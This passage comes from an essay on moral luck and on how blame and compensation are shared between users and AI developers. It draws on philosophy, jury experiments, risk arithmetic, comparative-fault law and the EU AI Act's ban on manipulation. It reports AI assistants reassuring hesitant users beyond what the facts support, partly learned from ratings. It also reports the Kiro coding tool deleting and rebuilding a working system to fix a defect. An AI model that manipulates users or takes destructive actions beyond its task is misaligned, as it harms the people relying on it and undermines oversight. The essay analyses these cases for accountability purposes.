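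Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence, overall blame seems to correspond to the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. But he also thinks that holding people accountable for what they don't control resembles strict liability, which "may have its legal uses but seems irrational as a moral position". He finds it hard to give up either the belief that outcomes affect blame or the belief that people aren't to blame for what they don't control, and he thinks the problem has no satisfactory solution.

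Robert Hartman thinks outcomes add to blame. *Moral Luck*, Andrew Khoury's survey of the debate, summarises one of Hartman's arguments. It starts from luck in circumstances, whose effect on blame is easier to accept. If two judges would both take a bribe, but only one is offered a bribe and takes it, most people blame only him, although neither judge controlled who would receive the offer. Hartman argues that if luck can affect blame in this way, luck in outcomes can too.

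The weak point is that the corrupt judge did something the other judge didn't, whereas Alder and Birch did exactly the same things. The difference between them came later, when a particular woman opened one app and not the other. Many philosophers therefore accept that luck in circumstances can affect blame but deny that luck in outcomes can. Their critics reply that people lack control in both cases, so there is no good reason to treat the two kinds of luck differently.

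### Being to blame for more

Michael Zimmerman distinguishes what someone is responsible for (the scope of their responsibility) from how responsible they are (its degree). Alder is responsible for a woman's lost savings and Birch isn't, so Alder's responsibility is wider in scope. But they are responsible to the same degree, and Zimmerman thinks only the degree determines how blameworthy someone is.

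This lets Alder's user say truthfully that the company is to blame for her loss, without implying that Birch's engineers behaved any better. It also explains why people might think Alder is more to blame, since being to blame for more things is easy to confuse with being more to blame.

Zimmerman's view becomes much harder to accept when he extends it to circumstances. Suppose a third company, Cedar, would have released the same untested assistant but never raised the money to build one. On his view, Cedar's founders are as blameworthy as Alder's staff, even though there is nothing they are to blame for. Khoury points out that almost anyone would freely have done almost anything if some factor beyond her control had been different, so the view implies that we are all both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy.

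Someone could accept what Zimmerman says about Alder and Birch but reject what he says about Cedar. A fairly good reason to do so is that Alder and Birch exposed real people to a risk, while Cedar exposed nobody.

### Harm as evidence of carelessness

Another explanation for blaming Alder more is that outsiders rarely know how careful a company was, and harm to a user is evidence that it wasn't careful enough.

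Suppose half of all companies are careful, and their assistants seriously harm a user in one conversation in 100 million. The other half are careless, and their assistants do so in one conversation in 10 million. If a company's assistant harms someone within its first 100,000 conversations, the probability that the company is careless rises from 50% to about 91%. If it harms nobody, the probability falls only to about 49.8%. One harmed user is therefore a good reason to investigate a small company, but a clean record is almost no evidence that the company is careful.

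This can't justify blaming Alder more than Birch, because we already know they were equally careless. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* argues that we use consequences as a proxy for people's mental states, and that the proxy makes our judgments less accurate once we have better evidence. For a real company, that evidence would be its test results and internal warnings.

### How people judge the lucky and the unlucky

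Philosophers usually assume that people blame an unlucky person more than a lucky one who acted the same way, even when they compare the two cases directly. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery tested this with two stories in *No luck for moral luck* (2019). In the first, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone, and he either drowns or stays where he is. In the second, which is closer to releasing an untested chatbot, a toymaker doesn't test the paint he buys from a company that has had problems with lead. Either three children die of lead poisoning or the paint turns out to be safe.

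Some participants read only one ending, and others read both and rated both people.

| Judgment | Bath: gap between people who read different endings | Bath: gave equal ratings after reading both | Toymaker: gap between people who read different endings | Toymaker: gave equal ratings after reading both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | 0.44 | 89% | 0.36 | 89% |
| How blameworthy the person was | 0.39 | 87% | 0.33 | 83% |
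| How much punishment she or he deserved | 0.79 | 64% | 1.07 | 55% |

The gaps are measured in standard deviations. For the bath story, 196 people read one ending and 95 read both. For the toymaker story, 254 read one ending and 320 read both.

Most people who saw both endings blamed the lucky and unlucky agents equally, as the Control Principle requires, but they were much more divided about punishment. People who saw only one ending assigned more blame when someone had died. Seeing only one ending is more realistic, because we usually hear about a company only after something has gone wrong.

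Another experiment, with 566 people, helps explain the extra blame. Those who read that the boy had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he was safe. The first group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have realised the risk was high, but didn't think she had known more about it. In the toymaker story, such differences could account for all of the outcome's effect on blame, but only part of its effect on punishment.

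Hindsight bias is judging a harm to have been more likely because it happened. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń, reports ten experiments on it with 2,043 participants in total. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers, and a flood either follows or doesn't. Asking participants to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did asking them to imagine a different outcome. Having an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand worked best. Anyone judging Alder should likewise find out how likely such a loss was when the company released its assistant.

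The evidence is mixed. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an earlier study by Fiery Cushman in which a woman welding metal either burns her partner or doesn't. The outcome made essentially no difference to how wrong people thought her act was, but it affected how much they blamed her. Judgments about punishment may also depend on what is at stake. When Kneer and Machery asked people directly about the two mothers, only 32% completely agreed that they deserved the same punishment. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* reports 59% for a story in which the victims were plants.

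Reading two endings side by side may also encourage people to be consistent, since the only difference is obvious. Someone might rate the two toymakers equally in a survey and still be far angrier with the one whose toys killed her child. So the results show that most people accept the Control Principle on reflection, at least for blame, but not that they apply it in everyday life. Majority agreement also can't settle whether the principle is true.

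### Whether luck means a lack of control

Steven Hales (2019), in *Moral Luck and Control*, argues that the usual definition of moral luck doesn't work. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Moral luck occurs only when factors beyond a person's control affect how much praise or blame she deserves.
2. The more control someone has over an event, the less the event depends on chance.
3. So moral luck should occur only when a person has little control and chance plays a large part.
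4. But some cases of moral luck don't fit this pattern.
5. So either moral luck doesn't exist or philosophers are deeply mistaken about what it is.

One of Hales's cases is Chris Kyle, an American sniper who killed a man in Iraq from about 2,100 yards and called it "a straight-up luck shot". Hales thinks Kyle had as much control over his shooting as anyone alive, but the shot was very unlikely to succeed. Whether the shot earned him praise or blame depends on whether the war was just.

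Sometimes a person has little control over an outcome even though chance plays little part in it. Oskar and Jack Yufe were identical twins, born in Trinidad in 1933 to a Jewish father and a Catholic German mother. Their parents separated six months later. Oskar went to Germany with his mother and became an enthusiastic member of the Hitler Youth. Jack stayed with his father, grew up Jewish and later joined the Israeli navy. Neither boy chose his upbringing, but given that upbringing, each was very likely to turn out as he did.

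The fourth step of the argument is open to doubt, because Kyle's case may fit the pattern. He had great control compared with other snipers, but if we measure control by how often such a shot would succeed, he had little control over whether this one hit. Hales replies that if even Kyle lacked control, nobody controls anything in a meaningful way. That doesn't seem to follow, because Kyle still fully controlled whether he fired.

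The puzzle about Alder and Birch also remains without the word "luck", because we can still ask why something that neither company controlled should make one of them more blameworthy. Hartman similarly says that the debate is about a tension in our thinking about responsibility, not about luck as such.

But Hales is right that we should distinguish control from chance. In *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, Neil Levy (2019) gives the example of Newt, who drives recklessly down a high street on the morning of a parade and hits Hedgehog. Newt didn't control whether anyone was in her way, but she can't call it bad luck that she hit someone, because people who drive like that near a crowd usually do. Levy thinks an event is lucky or unlucky only if it could easily have failed to happen.

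### A billion conversations

A company with enough users is in Newt's position. Suppose that a careless assistant leads to serious harm in one conversation in 10 million, and that what happens in one conversation doesn't affect the others. If *p* is the probability of harm in each conversation, the probability of no harm in *n* conversations is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Conversations | Expected number of serious harms | Probability of at least one |
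|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 10 million | 1 | About 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | More than 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Practically certain |

With a billion conversations, the probability of harming nobody is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is small enough to ignore.

Alder had 100,000 conversations and can truthfully say that about 99 out of 100 equally careless companies of its size would have harmed nobody, which a company with a billion conversations can't say. Before release, the larger company should have expected about 100 victims if it knew the failure rate. Even if it didn't, it could have known that a very rare failure would happen many times across that many conversations.

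We can therefore blame the large company more than Alder without deciding whether outcomes matter. It exposed people to 10,000 times as much total risk, and it did so before anyone came to harm. Its failure to test is also harder to excuse, because testing a model costs about the same however many people will use it. Even if the company became popular by luck, it can see how many users it has and test the assistant again as the number grows.

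Which users suffer is still a matter of luck, because any one conversation is very unlikely to end badly. The exact number of victims is also partly luck. It will usually be between 80 and 120, and if one company harms 80 people and an equally careless one harms 120, the problem of Alder and Birch arises again.

The calculation also assumes that conversations are independent, which may be false because every user talks to the same model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update contains a flaw that harms a user in one conversation in a million, and that the model is otherwise harmless. The average rate is still one in 10 million. But over a billion conversations, the company has a 90% chance of harming nobody and a 10% chance of harming about 1,000 people.

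In that case, even a huge company could say it was unlucky. But its excuse is weaker than Alder's, because the company could look before release for a flaw that affects every copy of the model, whereas nobody could have checked in advance which woman would happen to open Alder's app.

### Useful products that are certain to harm someone

Car manufacturers know that people will die in their cars, and makers of common medicines know that a few patients will have terrible reactions. We don't usually blame them for selling these products. If selling a product that is certain to harm someone were enough for blame, we would have to blame the makers of almost every widely used product, including a chatbot that gives very good advice.

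This reply is correct but incomplete. In the earlier example, a careful company's assistant seriously harmed a user in one conversation in 100 million, so it would still harm about ten users in a billion conversations. A careless company of the same size would harm about 100. Its carelessness would account for about 90 of those victims, although nobody could tell which ten would have been harmed anyway.

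A company with many users can't excuse itself by saying that harm was too unlikely to worry about, but this doesn't show that it was wrong to take the risk. That depends on what people gain from the product and how easily the company could have made it safer. A car has to move fast to be useful, even though speed makes it more dangerous, but an assistant can help people without reassuring them for no good reason. People also know that cars crash, whereas the women who trusted Alder's assistant and Mara's had little idea why it sounded so sure.

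### Blame and compensation

Even if Alder and Birch deserve equal blame, only Alder has someone to compensate. Compensation is meant to repair an actual loss, so it may be $40,000 for a small lapse and nothing for a disgraceful one that cost users no money.

In Williams's example of agent-regret, the careful lorry driver will feel something about the child's death that a bystander wouldn't, and he may want to compensate the family. Susan Wolf thinks there is a virtue in taking responsibility for the consequences of our actions, even when we aren't to blame for them. Some philosophers use this to explain why Alder seems worse than Birch. They argue that we rightly expect more from Alder after the loss, then mistake that expectation for a judgment that it is more blameworthy. Critics answer that many people do judge the unlucky person to be more blameworthy, and don't just expect more from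 him.

Someone who thinks Alder and Birch are equally to blame may find it unfair that only Alder pays. One solution is for companies to contribute to a common fund in proportion to the risks they create. Alder and Birch each had about a 1% chance of costing someone $40,000, so each would pay $400. A hundred such companies would together pay $40,000, enough to cover the one loss they would cause on average. The user would get her money back, and no company would pay more because of which app she happened to open.

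## Dividing responsibility between user and developer

Mara could have asked her friend for the restaurant's accounts, and in version B the company could have tested how its assistant talks to hesitant people. If both were careless, their blame may not divide into shares that add up to 100%, but a court that has to divide $40,000 between them needs shares that do, such as 30% for Mara and 70% for the company.

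### Whether there is a fixed amount to divide

Michael Zimmerman denies that one party's responsibility shrinks because another party is also responsible. In a passage that Kiener quotes, he distinguishes being fully responsible for something from being solely responsible for it, and says responsibility is "not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither can claim to deserve only half the blame because the other also fired.

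The answer is less clear if it took both bullets to kill him. Bernstein, whom Kiener also discusses, holds that a person's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to her causal contribution. But Kiener points out that we can't measure that contribution until we choose a theory of causation. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin contributed less than a lone killer would have. If it means making a difference, each contributed more than when one bullet was enough, because the man would have lived if either had not fired. Mara's loss is like the case where both bullets were needed, assuming the accounts would have put her off, because she would have kept her money if either the assistant had been more cautious or she had checked them.

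Compensation does have a fixed total, because what the company pays Mara and what she bears herself must add up to her $40,000 loss. If two companies were each fully to blame and each paid for the whole loss, she would receive $80,000.

Confusing blame with compensation leads to mistakes about both. Mara's carelessness does not make the company less blameworthy, because the company skipped its tests before it had heard of her, and nothing she did later gave it a better reason for skipping them. Nor does the company's negligence show that Mara was careful. But even if the company is fully blameworthy, it does not follow that it must pay for everything when Mara ignored an obvious danger.

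The assistant can still reduce Mara's blame by misleading her, but this doesn't by itself shift her blame to the company. If an innocent misprint in a newspaper had misled her, she would have a similar excuse, but nobody would be to blame in her place.

### Five ways to set the shares

Even for compensation, people disagree about what the shares should measure.

One candidate is causal contribution. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* points out that courts don't always follow clear principles when they divide a loss among several wrongdoers, and suggests using the theory of cooperative games. The Shapley value gives each party the average amount that its conduct adds to the loss, over every order in which we could add the parties. Suppose Mara's conduct alone would have caused no loss, the company's alone would have caused none, and the two together caused a loss of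 $40,000. Whichever party we add last accounts for the whole loss, and each comes last in half of the orders, so each gets

½ × $0 + ½ × $40,000 = $20,000

If a separate app maker's conduct had also been necessary, each of the three would bear about $13,333 of the loss. Mara's share would fall by a third even though she had done the same thing. This may be a fair way to divide the loss, but it would be a strange measure of her blame. The method also gives the same result in version A as in version B, because the line about the kitchen was as necessary to the loss as the reassurance.

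*Causal Comparisons*, by the legal scholar Strassfeld, defends comparing causes partly because this avoids weighing a company's strict liability against a victim's carelessness, which have no common measure. His method combines a judgment of comparative responsibility with a judgment of how much events would have had to differ to prevent the harm. One message from Mara to her friend would have prevented it, but in version A, so would one different sentence from the assistant. The second judgment therefore doesn't clearly favour either of them.

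The shares could instead depend on how much each party was at fault. In version A, Mara was only a little careless, but she would bear the whole loss because the company did nothing wrong. In version B, her share would depend on how her fault compared with the company's. It would be smaller if the company had recklessly ignored a warning than if it had merely failed to run a test.

A third possibility is to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the harm most easily. In a single conversation that was probably Mara, who only had to send a message, but across all conversations it may be the company. If 50,000 users a year ask about investments and each spends an hour checking for unjustified reassurance, that is 50,000 hours spent on a problem the company might greatly reduce with one round of tests. Sensible investors would spend some of those hours on checks anyway, though, because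 restaurants fail for many reasons.

Another basis for dividing responsibility is who benefits. The company earns money from a popular assistant and can spread the cost of a few losses over all its customers. Roger Traynor, a California judge, made a similar argument about manufacturers in 1944, writing that they could insure against injuries and treat them "as a cost of doing business". But Mara also hoped to benefit, and she would have kept any profit from the restaurant.

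The company may have a reason to pay even in version A because it benefited. Adams (2014) argues that people who take a reasonable risk can become responsible for a bad outcome, and owe compensation for it, without being at fault. He thinks much of this responsibility arises because people count on each other. He also thinks several people often share ownership of a risk. Here, both Mara and the company chose to run risks.

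Finally, responsibility could be divided according to each party's knowledge of the risk, which gives quite different answers in the two versions. In one, only Mara could have noticed that a sentence about a kitchen was making her think of her grandmother, while in the other, the company was much better placed to discover that its assistant reassured hesitant people.

| Basis | Version A | Version B |
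|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Equal shares, if both were necessary | Equal shares, if both were necessary |
| Degree of fault | All on Mara | Divided, depending on how careless each was |
| Ability to prevent the harm | Mostly Mara | Mara for her own loss, the company across all its users |
| Benefit | Some on the company | More on the company, since reassurance raised its ratings |
| Knowledge of the risk | Mostly Mara | The company for the assistant's habit, Mara for the missing accounts |

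Fault seems the best starting point in version B, because it explains why the company should pay Mara and why she may have to bear part of the loss. Knowledge and the ability to prevent harm help us judge how serious each party's fault was. Benefit is a better reason for a common fund or insurance than for a finding against one company, since a company can profit from a product without treating anyone badly.

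### The arithmetic of comparative fault

Under comparative fault, a court reduces an injured person's compensation by her own percentage of fault. If the loss is *L* and Mara's share of the fault is *f*, she recovers

*L* × (1 − *f*)

A user who loses $40,000 and is 30% at fault recovers $28,000. If she is 60% at fault, she recovers $16,000 under a pure comparative fault rule. But many American states give nothing to a victim whose fault reaches a certain level, and under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any fault loses the claim.

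| Mara's share of the fault | Pure comparative fault | No recovery at 50% or more | No recovery above 50% | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $39,600 | $39,600 | $39,600 | $0 |
| 30% | $28,000 | $28,000 | $28,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $16,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls these sudden drops liability cliffs. In a state that bars recovery above 50% fault, Mara loses $20,000 if the jury raises her share from 50% to 51%. Under the pure rule, the same change costs her $400. Nobody can measure carelessness to within one percentage point, so it is hard to justify a $20,000 loss based on one.

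When several companies are at fault, the amount Mara collects also depends on which of them can pay. Suppose a jury puts 30% of the fault on Mara, 20% on the developer and 50% on the maker of a budgeting app, which has gone bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, Mara collects $8,000 from the developer. If the companies are jointly and severally liable, she can collect the full $28,000 from the developer alone. Some states instead divide the bankrupt company's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. If Mara counts as one of those parties, she takes on another $12,000 of the loss and the developer another $8,000, so she collects $16,000.

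### Users who helped to shape the influence

A user may ask for the influence that later harms her. Suppose Mara tells the assistant to play her biggest fan, who thinks all her ideas are brilliant, and then asks it about the restaurant. She knows why it agrees with her, so she can't reasonably treat its praise as a second opinion. Her share of the fault should be much larger than in version B. The company may still be at fault if the assistant dropped the role to give what looked like serious financial advice, or if the role-play went on for months and she had stopped treating it as pretend.

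A user who gets four cautious replies and keeps rephrasing the question until the assistant approves bears more responsibility, because she has read four warnings and ignored them. But if the assistant gave way merely because she kept asking, that is a more serious flaw in the product, since people who badly want a particular answer are likely to keep asking. The user's fault and the product's flaw can both be serious.

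Users are easier to excuse when the influence comes from a saved preference. Mara may have chosen an "encouraging" style two years earlier, when she wanted help with running. Few people would expect that setting to affect an opinion about an investment. Her choice contributed to the influence, but she could hardly have foreseen it, whereas the company could have tested the setting on financial questions.

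### Children and vulnerable adults

Kiener mentions a case in which Amazon's Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. If she had done so, it would have been absurd to call her 30% at fault for trusting it. Older teenagers may understand some risks well enough to bear a small share of the responsibility, but a company that expects teenagers to use its product should also expect them to show less mature judgment than adults.

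A parent who ignored obvious signs of trouble may also be at fault. But when a child is not to blame, we don't have to assign her share of the responsibility to an adult. If her parents were careful, the company should pay for the whole loss for which it is liable.

An adult user's vulnerability can partly excuse the user, and it can also make a company more blameworthy if the company could have noticed it. If a company's model responds to signs of vulnerability, as Williams and colleagues' model did, the company can at least test how the model behaves when users show those signs.

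### When the user harms someone else

Suppose again that $10,000 of the money belonged to Mara's sister, who did nothing careless, so no rule about a victim's own fault would reduce her claim. If a jury put 60% of the fault for her loss on Mara and 40% on the company, and each owed only its own share, the company would pay the sister $4,000 and Mara would owe her $6,000. Mara might no longer have that money. Under joint and several liability, the company could have to pay the sister all $10,000.

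The company might argue that Mara's free choice to invest her sister's money broke the connection between the assistant and the loss. The philosopher Blomberg rejects a moral version of this argument. In one of his examples, Stringer arranges for Omar to learn who murdered the person he loved. As Stringer predicted, Omar freely decides to kill the murderer. Blomberg says that no legal system he knows of would hold Stringer criminally liable, but that Stringer can still be fully blameworthy for the killing, along with Omar.

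Version B is a weaker case against the company, because nobody there predicted that Mara would spend her sister's savings. If Blomberg is right, Mara's free choice doesn't excuse the company, but the company must still be shown to be at fault for the risk to her sister. Fault would be easier to show if the assistant had information about whose money it was and approved the spending anyway.

### Deployers who change the instructions

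Suppose the maker of the budgeting app instructs the model to keep users calm and confident. In tests, the model reassures 30 of 100 hesitant users without the instruction and 80 of 100 with it. If the instruction never makes the model more cautious, it accounts for 50 of the 80 reassuring replies, or 62.5%. Nobody can tell whether Mara's reply was one of the 50, but the figure is good evidence that the app maker made the problem much worse.

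How much the developer and the deployer are each at fault depends partly on what each company knew and tested. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, hold developers responsible for honestly documenting what their systems can and can't do, and deployers for the safeguards around their use. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the two companies can settle their shares of responsibility by contract. Mara never signed that contract, so it shouldn't reduce the total they owe her.

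### What a warning can shift to the user

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, argues that the disclaimers companies often cite in their defense don't make users responsible for harm. He compares them to a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail, that it doesn't know why, and that drivers shouldn't rely on them. Nobody would think this made the drivers responsible for the crashes. He argues that people will foreseeably ask chatbots for legal and medical advice and act on it, so the companies must make the answers safe or stop the chatbots from giving them.

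The comparison is a little unfair to chatbot companies, because a driver has no good substitute for brakes, while Mara could have asked an accountant. A warning can fairly shift some responsibility to a user if it describes a risk she can do something about. "The assistant may get dates and figures wrong" is such a warning, because she can look them up.

The same notice gives her little protection against unjustified reassurance. She could check every figure in the reply, find them all correct, and still feel surer than she should. She would notice the problem only if she knew how the assistant answers other hesitant people, which only the company can easily find out. A general notice therefore shifts very little responsibility for covert influence to the user.

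A more specific notice could state that the assistant tends to reassure hesitant people more than the facts support. Mara would have less excuse for ignoring this, but the notice would also prove that the company knew about the tendency and released the assistant anyway. Both would then be more blameworthy, so the total blame they share is not fixed.

Companies may also leave warnings out. MacCarthy cites a study that found warnings in fewer than 1% of models' answers to medical questions in 2025.

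### The nearest human and the capable adult

People often blame whoever was closest to an accident, even if that person controlled little of what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish's examples include airline pilots. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that pilots remain legally responsible throughout a flight, even though software controls a modern aircraft for most of it.

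Medsker and Virmani apply the idea to Kiro, an AI coding tool. In December 2025, an Amazon engineer gave it a software defect to fix, and it deleted and rebuilt the working system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because the engineer's permissions were too broad. Granting such broad permissions may have been a mistake, but that doesn't explain why the tool deleted a working system to fix a defect, or why Amazon's rule requiring two people to approve changes didn't cover the tool.

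Elish also worries about new forms of harm to consumers. Mara is the human nearest to the loss, and her mistake is the easiest to see. Anyone can read the conversation and find the payment on her bank statement, while the decision to train on ratings is somewhere in the company's files. But the comparison with a pilot fits her only partly, because a pilot may have seconds to take over from a failing system and Mara could have taken a week to think.

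Some people worry about excusing users too readily. If companies had to pay for every bad decision that followed a chatbot's advice, they might stop their chatbots from discussing money or health, and adults who use such advice sensibly would lose it. Telling someone that she wasn't really responsible for her own investment can also be insulting.

This worry is a good reason to give Mara some of the fault in version B, but not to excuse the company. Treating her as a capable adult also means giving her honest information to decide with, and the company's reassurance made that harder.

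### How people divide the blame in experiments

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with between 50 and about 160 people each, in the UK and the US. In the first, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to make money, and the system does it by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they blamed the AI 78 on average and the user 45. In a second experiment, where the user had ordered the hacking, the user's rating was 87 and the AI's was 47. How people divide blame therefore depends largely on who seems to have chosen the harmful act, and the nearest human doesn't always get most of it.

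A later experiment, with about 160 people, added the developer. In one version of the story, the developer had ignored tests showing that the system could attack banks, and in another, it had never run such tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both. Compared with the earlier experiment, ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had asked only for money, but ratings of the AI barely changed. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have blamed the developer without blaming the user less. They may have been treating the blame for humans as a fixed amount, the mistake that Zimmerman describes. But the new story also explained more about why the system was dangerous, which could reasonably have changed their view of the user.

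Nguyen and colleagues studied how people assign fault when they can't blame the AI. They asked 199 American adults to act as jurors in two of four stories and to divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system. Among the 190 who passed the checks on both stories, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. The researchers then told participants that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

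Without the AI, the victim or the user received noticeably more fault in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73%. Their shares would have stayed the same if the company had taken over the AI's share. Some of the increase is arithmetic, because removing one party and scaling the others up to 100% raises every remaining share. After the researchers allowed for that, the victim or user still received extra fault in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. One participant had put 10% on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. If Mara were the victim in that example, the rise from 10% to 25% would cost her $6,000.

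The study had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still included, so some participants may just have changed their minds. The participants also heard no lawyers and had no other jurors to argue with, and all had at least a bachelor's degree.

In the story closest to Mara's, a chatbot's user passes a weight-loss plan on to a friend with a history of kidney problems, who ignores the plan's advice to see a doctor. When the AI was excluded from the division of fault, participants assigned an average of 64% to the friend. With that share, he would recover nothing in a state that bars recovery above 50%. But the researchers had written the story so that the company did not contribute to causing the harm, and the chatbot had given a specific and useful warning. Mara received no such warning, so the result is weak evidence of how jurors would judge her.

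Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors change the percentages of fault they assign once they know about a liability cliff. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned only about rules without cliffs. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his claim, and gave the same reasons as before.

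The researchers propose making negligent deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. The proposal would help Mara's sister if jurors reassigned the AI's share of the fault to Mara. It wouldn't help Mara recover her own savings, because she is both the user and the victim, and any fault jurors reassigned to her would reduce her damages.

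## How courts and statutes handle unintended manipulation

A jury can divide the fault for Mara's loss only if some law makes the company liable to her. Legislators and judges have to act before philosophers agree on what manipulation is, and most of the laws that might help her don't use the word. The clearest exception is the European Union's AI Act, which bans some manipulative AI systems.

### The European ban

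Article 5(1)(a) of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. A company breaks it if four things are true.

1. The company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. These techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
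4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban seems to require intent to manipulate where it says "purposefully" but not where it says "effect". A lawyer for the company could reconcile the two by arguing that the ban applies only if a company deliberately chooses a manipulative technique, even if it doesn't want the technique's full effect. Version B would then escape the ban, because nobody chose reassurance as a technique. But the first draft of the Act, in 2021, covered only techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, so the lawmakers who added "effect" probably wanted to cover more than deliberate schemes.

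The European Commission takes the broader view in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, and includes systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulative techniques from training data that contain many examples of them, or it may learn to exploit the human feedback used in training. The Commission cites *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* for the first possibility. The Commission counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choices or "objectively" aims to, and accepts that the system itself may have this objective. This is close to Klenk's later view, which requires influence to have a function but not an intention.

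The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and leads them into dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest. The ban applies if the company could reasonably expect users to follow the advice and be seriously harmed, and it took no suitable precautions, even though it wanted to make everyone healthier.

The Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It also excludes harm from outside factors that a company can't foresee or control, such as events in a user's private life. Version A would probably fall outside the ban, since the company knew nothing about Mara's grandmother. Version B is harder to call incidental, because reassurance became common through its effect on hesitant people. The Commission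 doesn't define "incidental", but it seems to draw roughly the same line as the tendency condition.

Under the condition about precautions, whether identical behaviour counts as purposefully manipulative could depend on how careful the company was. That is an odd way to define manipulation, but it is less troubling as a rule for regulators, who mainly have to decide which company to fine.

The guidelines are also non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could still read "purposefully" more strictly. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because breaking them can lead to the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company facing such a fine could argue that a narrow interpretation should give "purposefully" its ordinary meaning. Authorities could also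 treat the same chatbot differently, since enforcement is "highly fragmented and decentralized", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The harm threshold excludes many cases in which manipulation does little damage. Financial loss can qualify, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing all of one's savings would probably be serious enough. Mara would have more trouble meeting the third condition, because the Commission requires a "substantially reduced" ability to make informed decisions. After one reassuring reply, she could still have asked for the accounts. Someone who had relied on the assistant's encouragement every evening for a year would have a stronger case.

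Mara could complain to a regulator if she lived in the EU, but a fine wouldn't return her $40,000. The Commission leaves compensation to other laws.

### Laws that don't require intent

European consumer law bans misleading and aggressive business practices. An authority can stop a practice that would be likely to lead an average consumer into a transaction she would otherwise have avoided, without having to show that it changed anyone's decision. Even accurate information can be misleading if a business presents it in the wrong way.

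The average-consumer standard assumes a person who is reasonably well informed and careful, so it fits some chatbots poorly. The model that Williams and colleagues trained gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone and harmful advice to a vulnerable 2%, so an average consumer might never have seen the problem. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act therefore let regulators consider particular individuals when a system tailors its influence to each person.

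American states are using consumer law in a similar way. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, alleging that it advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers, and the complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits aren't eight independent investigations (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A legal claim about marketing depends on a difference between what the company promised and what it sold, so a state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to manipulate anyone.

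In a negligence suit, an injured person has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused her loss. The evidence would be much the same as for moral fault, such as skipped tests and ignored warnings. A judge might weigh it with something like the Learned Hand formula.

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. The injured person argues that the design was defective, often by pointing to a safer design the company could have used, or that the company failed to warn of a danger. Under strict liability, even a careful manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defect. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which mostly ruled out these claims. However, Gervais and Nay (2026) observe in *The Phantom Agent* that courts have begun to analyse AI systems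 in terms of product design and foreseeable use.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older ones generally remain under the previous rules. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the person has shown that it is likely. The Commission had also proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

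The revised directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses like Mara's. American courts also often reject negligence and product claims for purely financial losses, with a narrow exception for claims against people who carelessly give false information to guide someone's business dealings.

| Law | What someone has to show | Who would receive the money | Main obstacle in version B |
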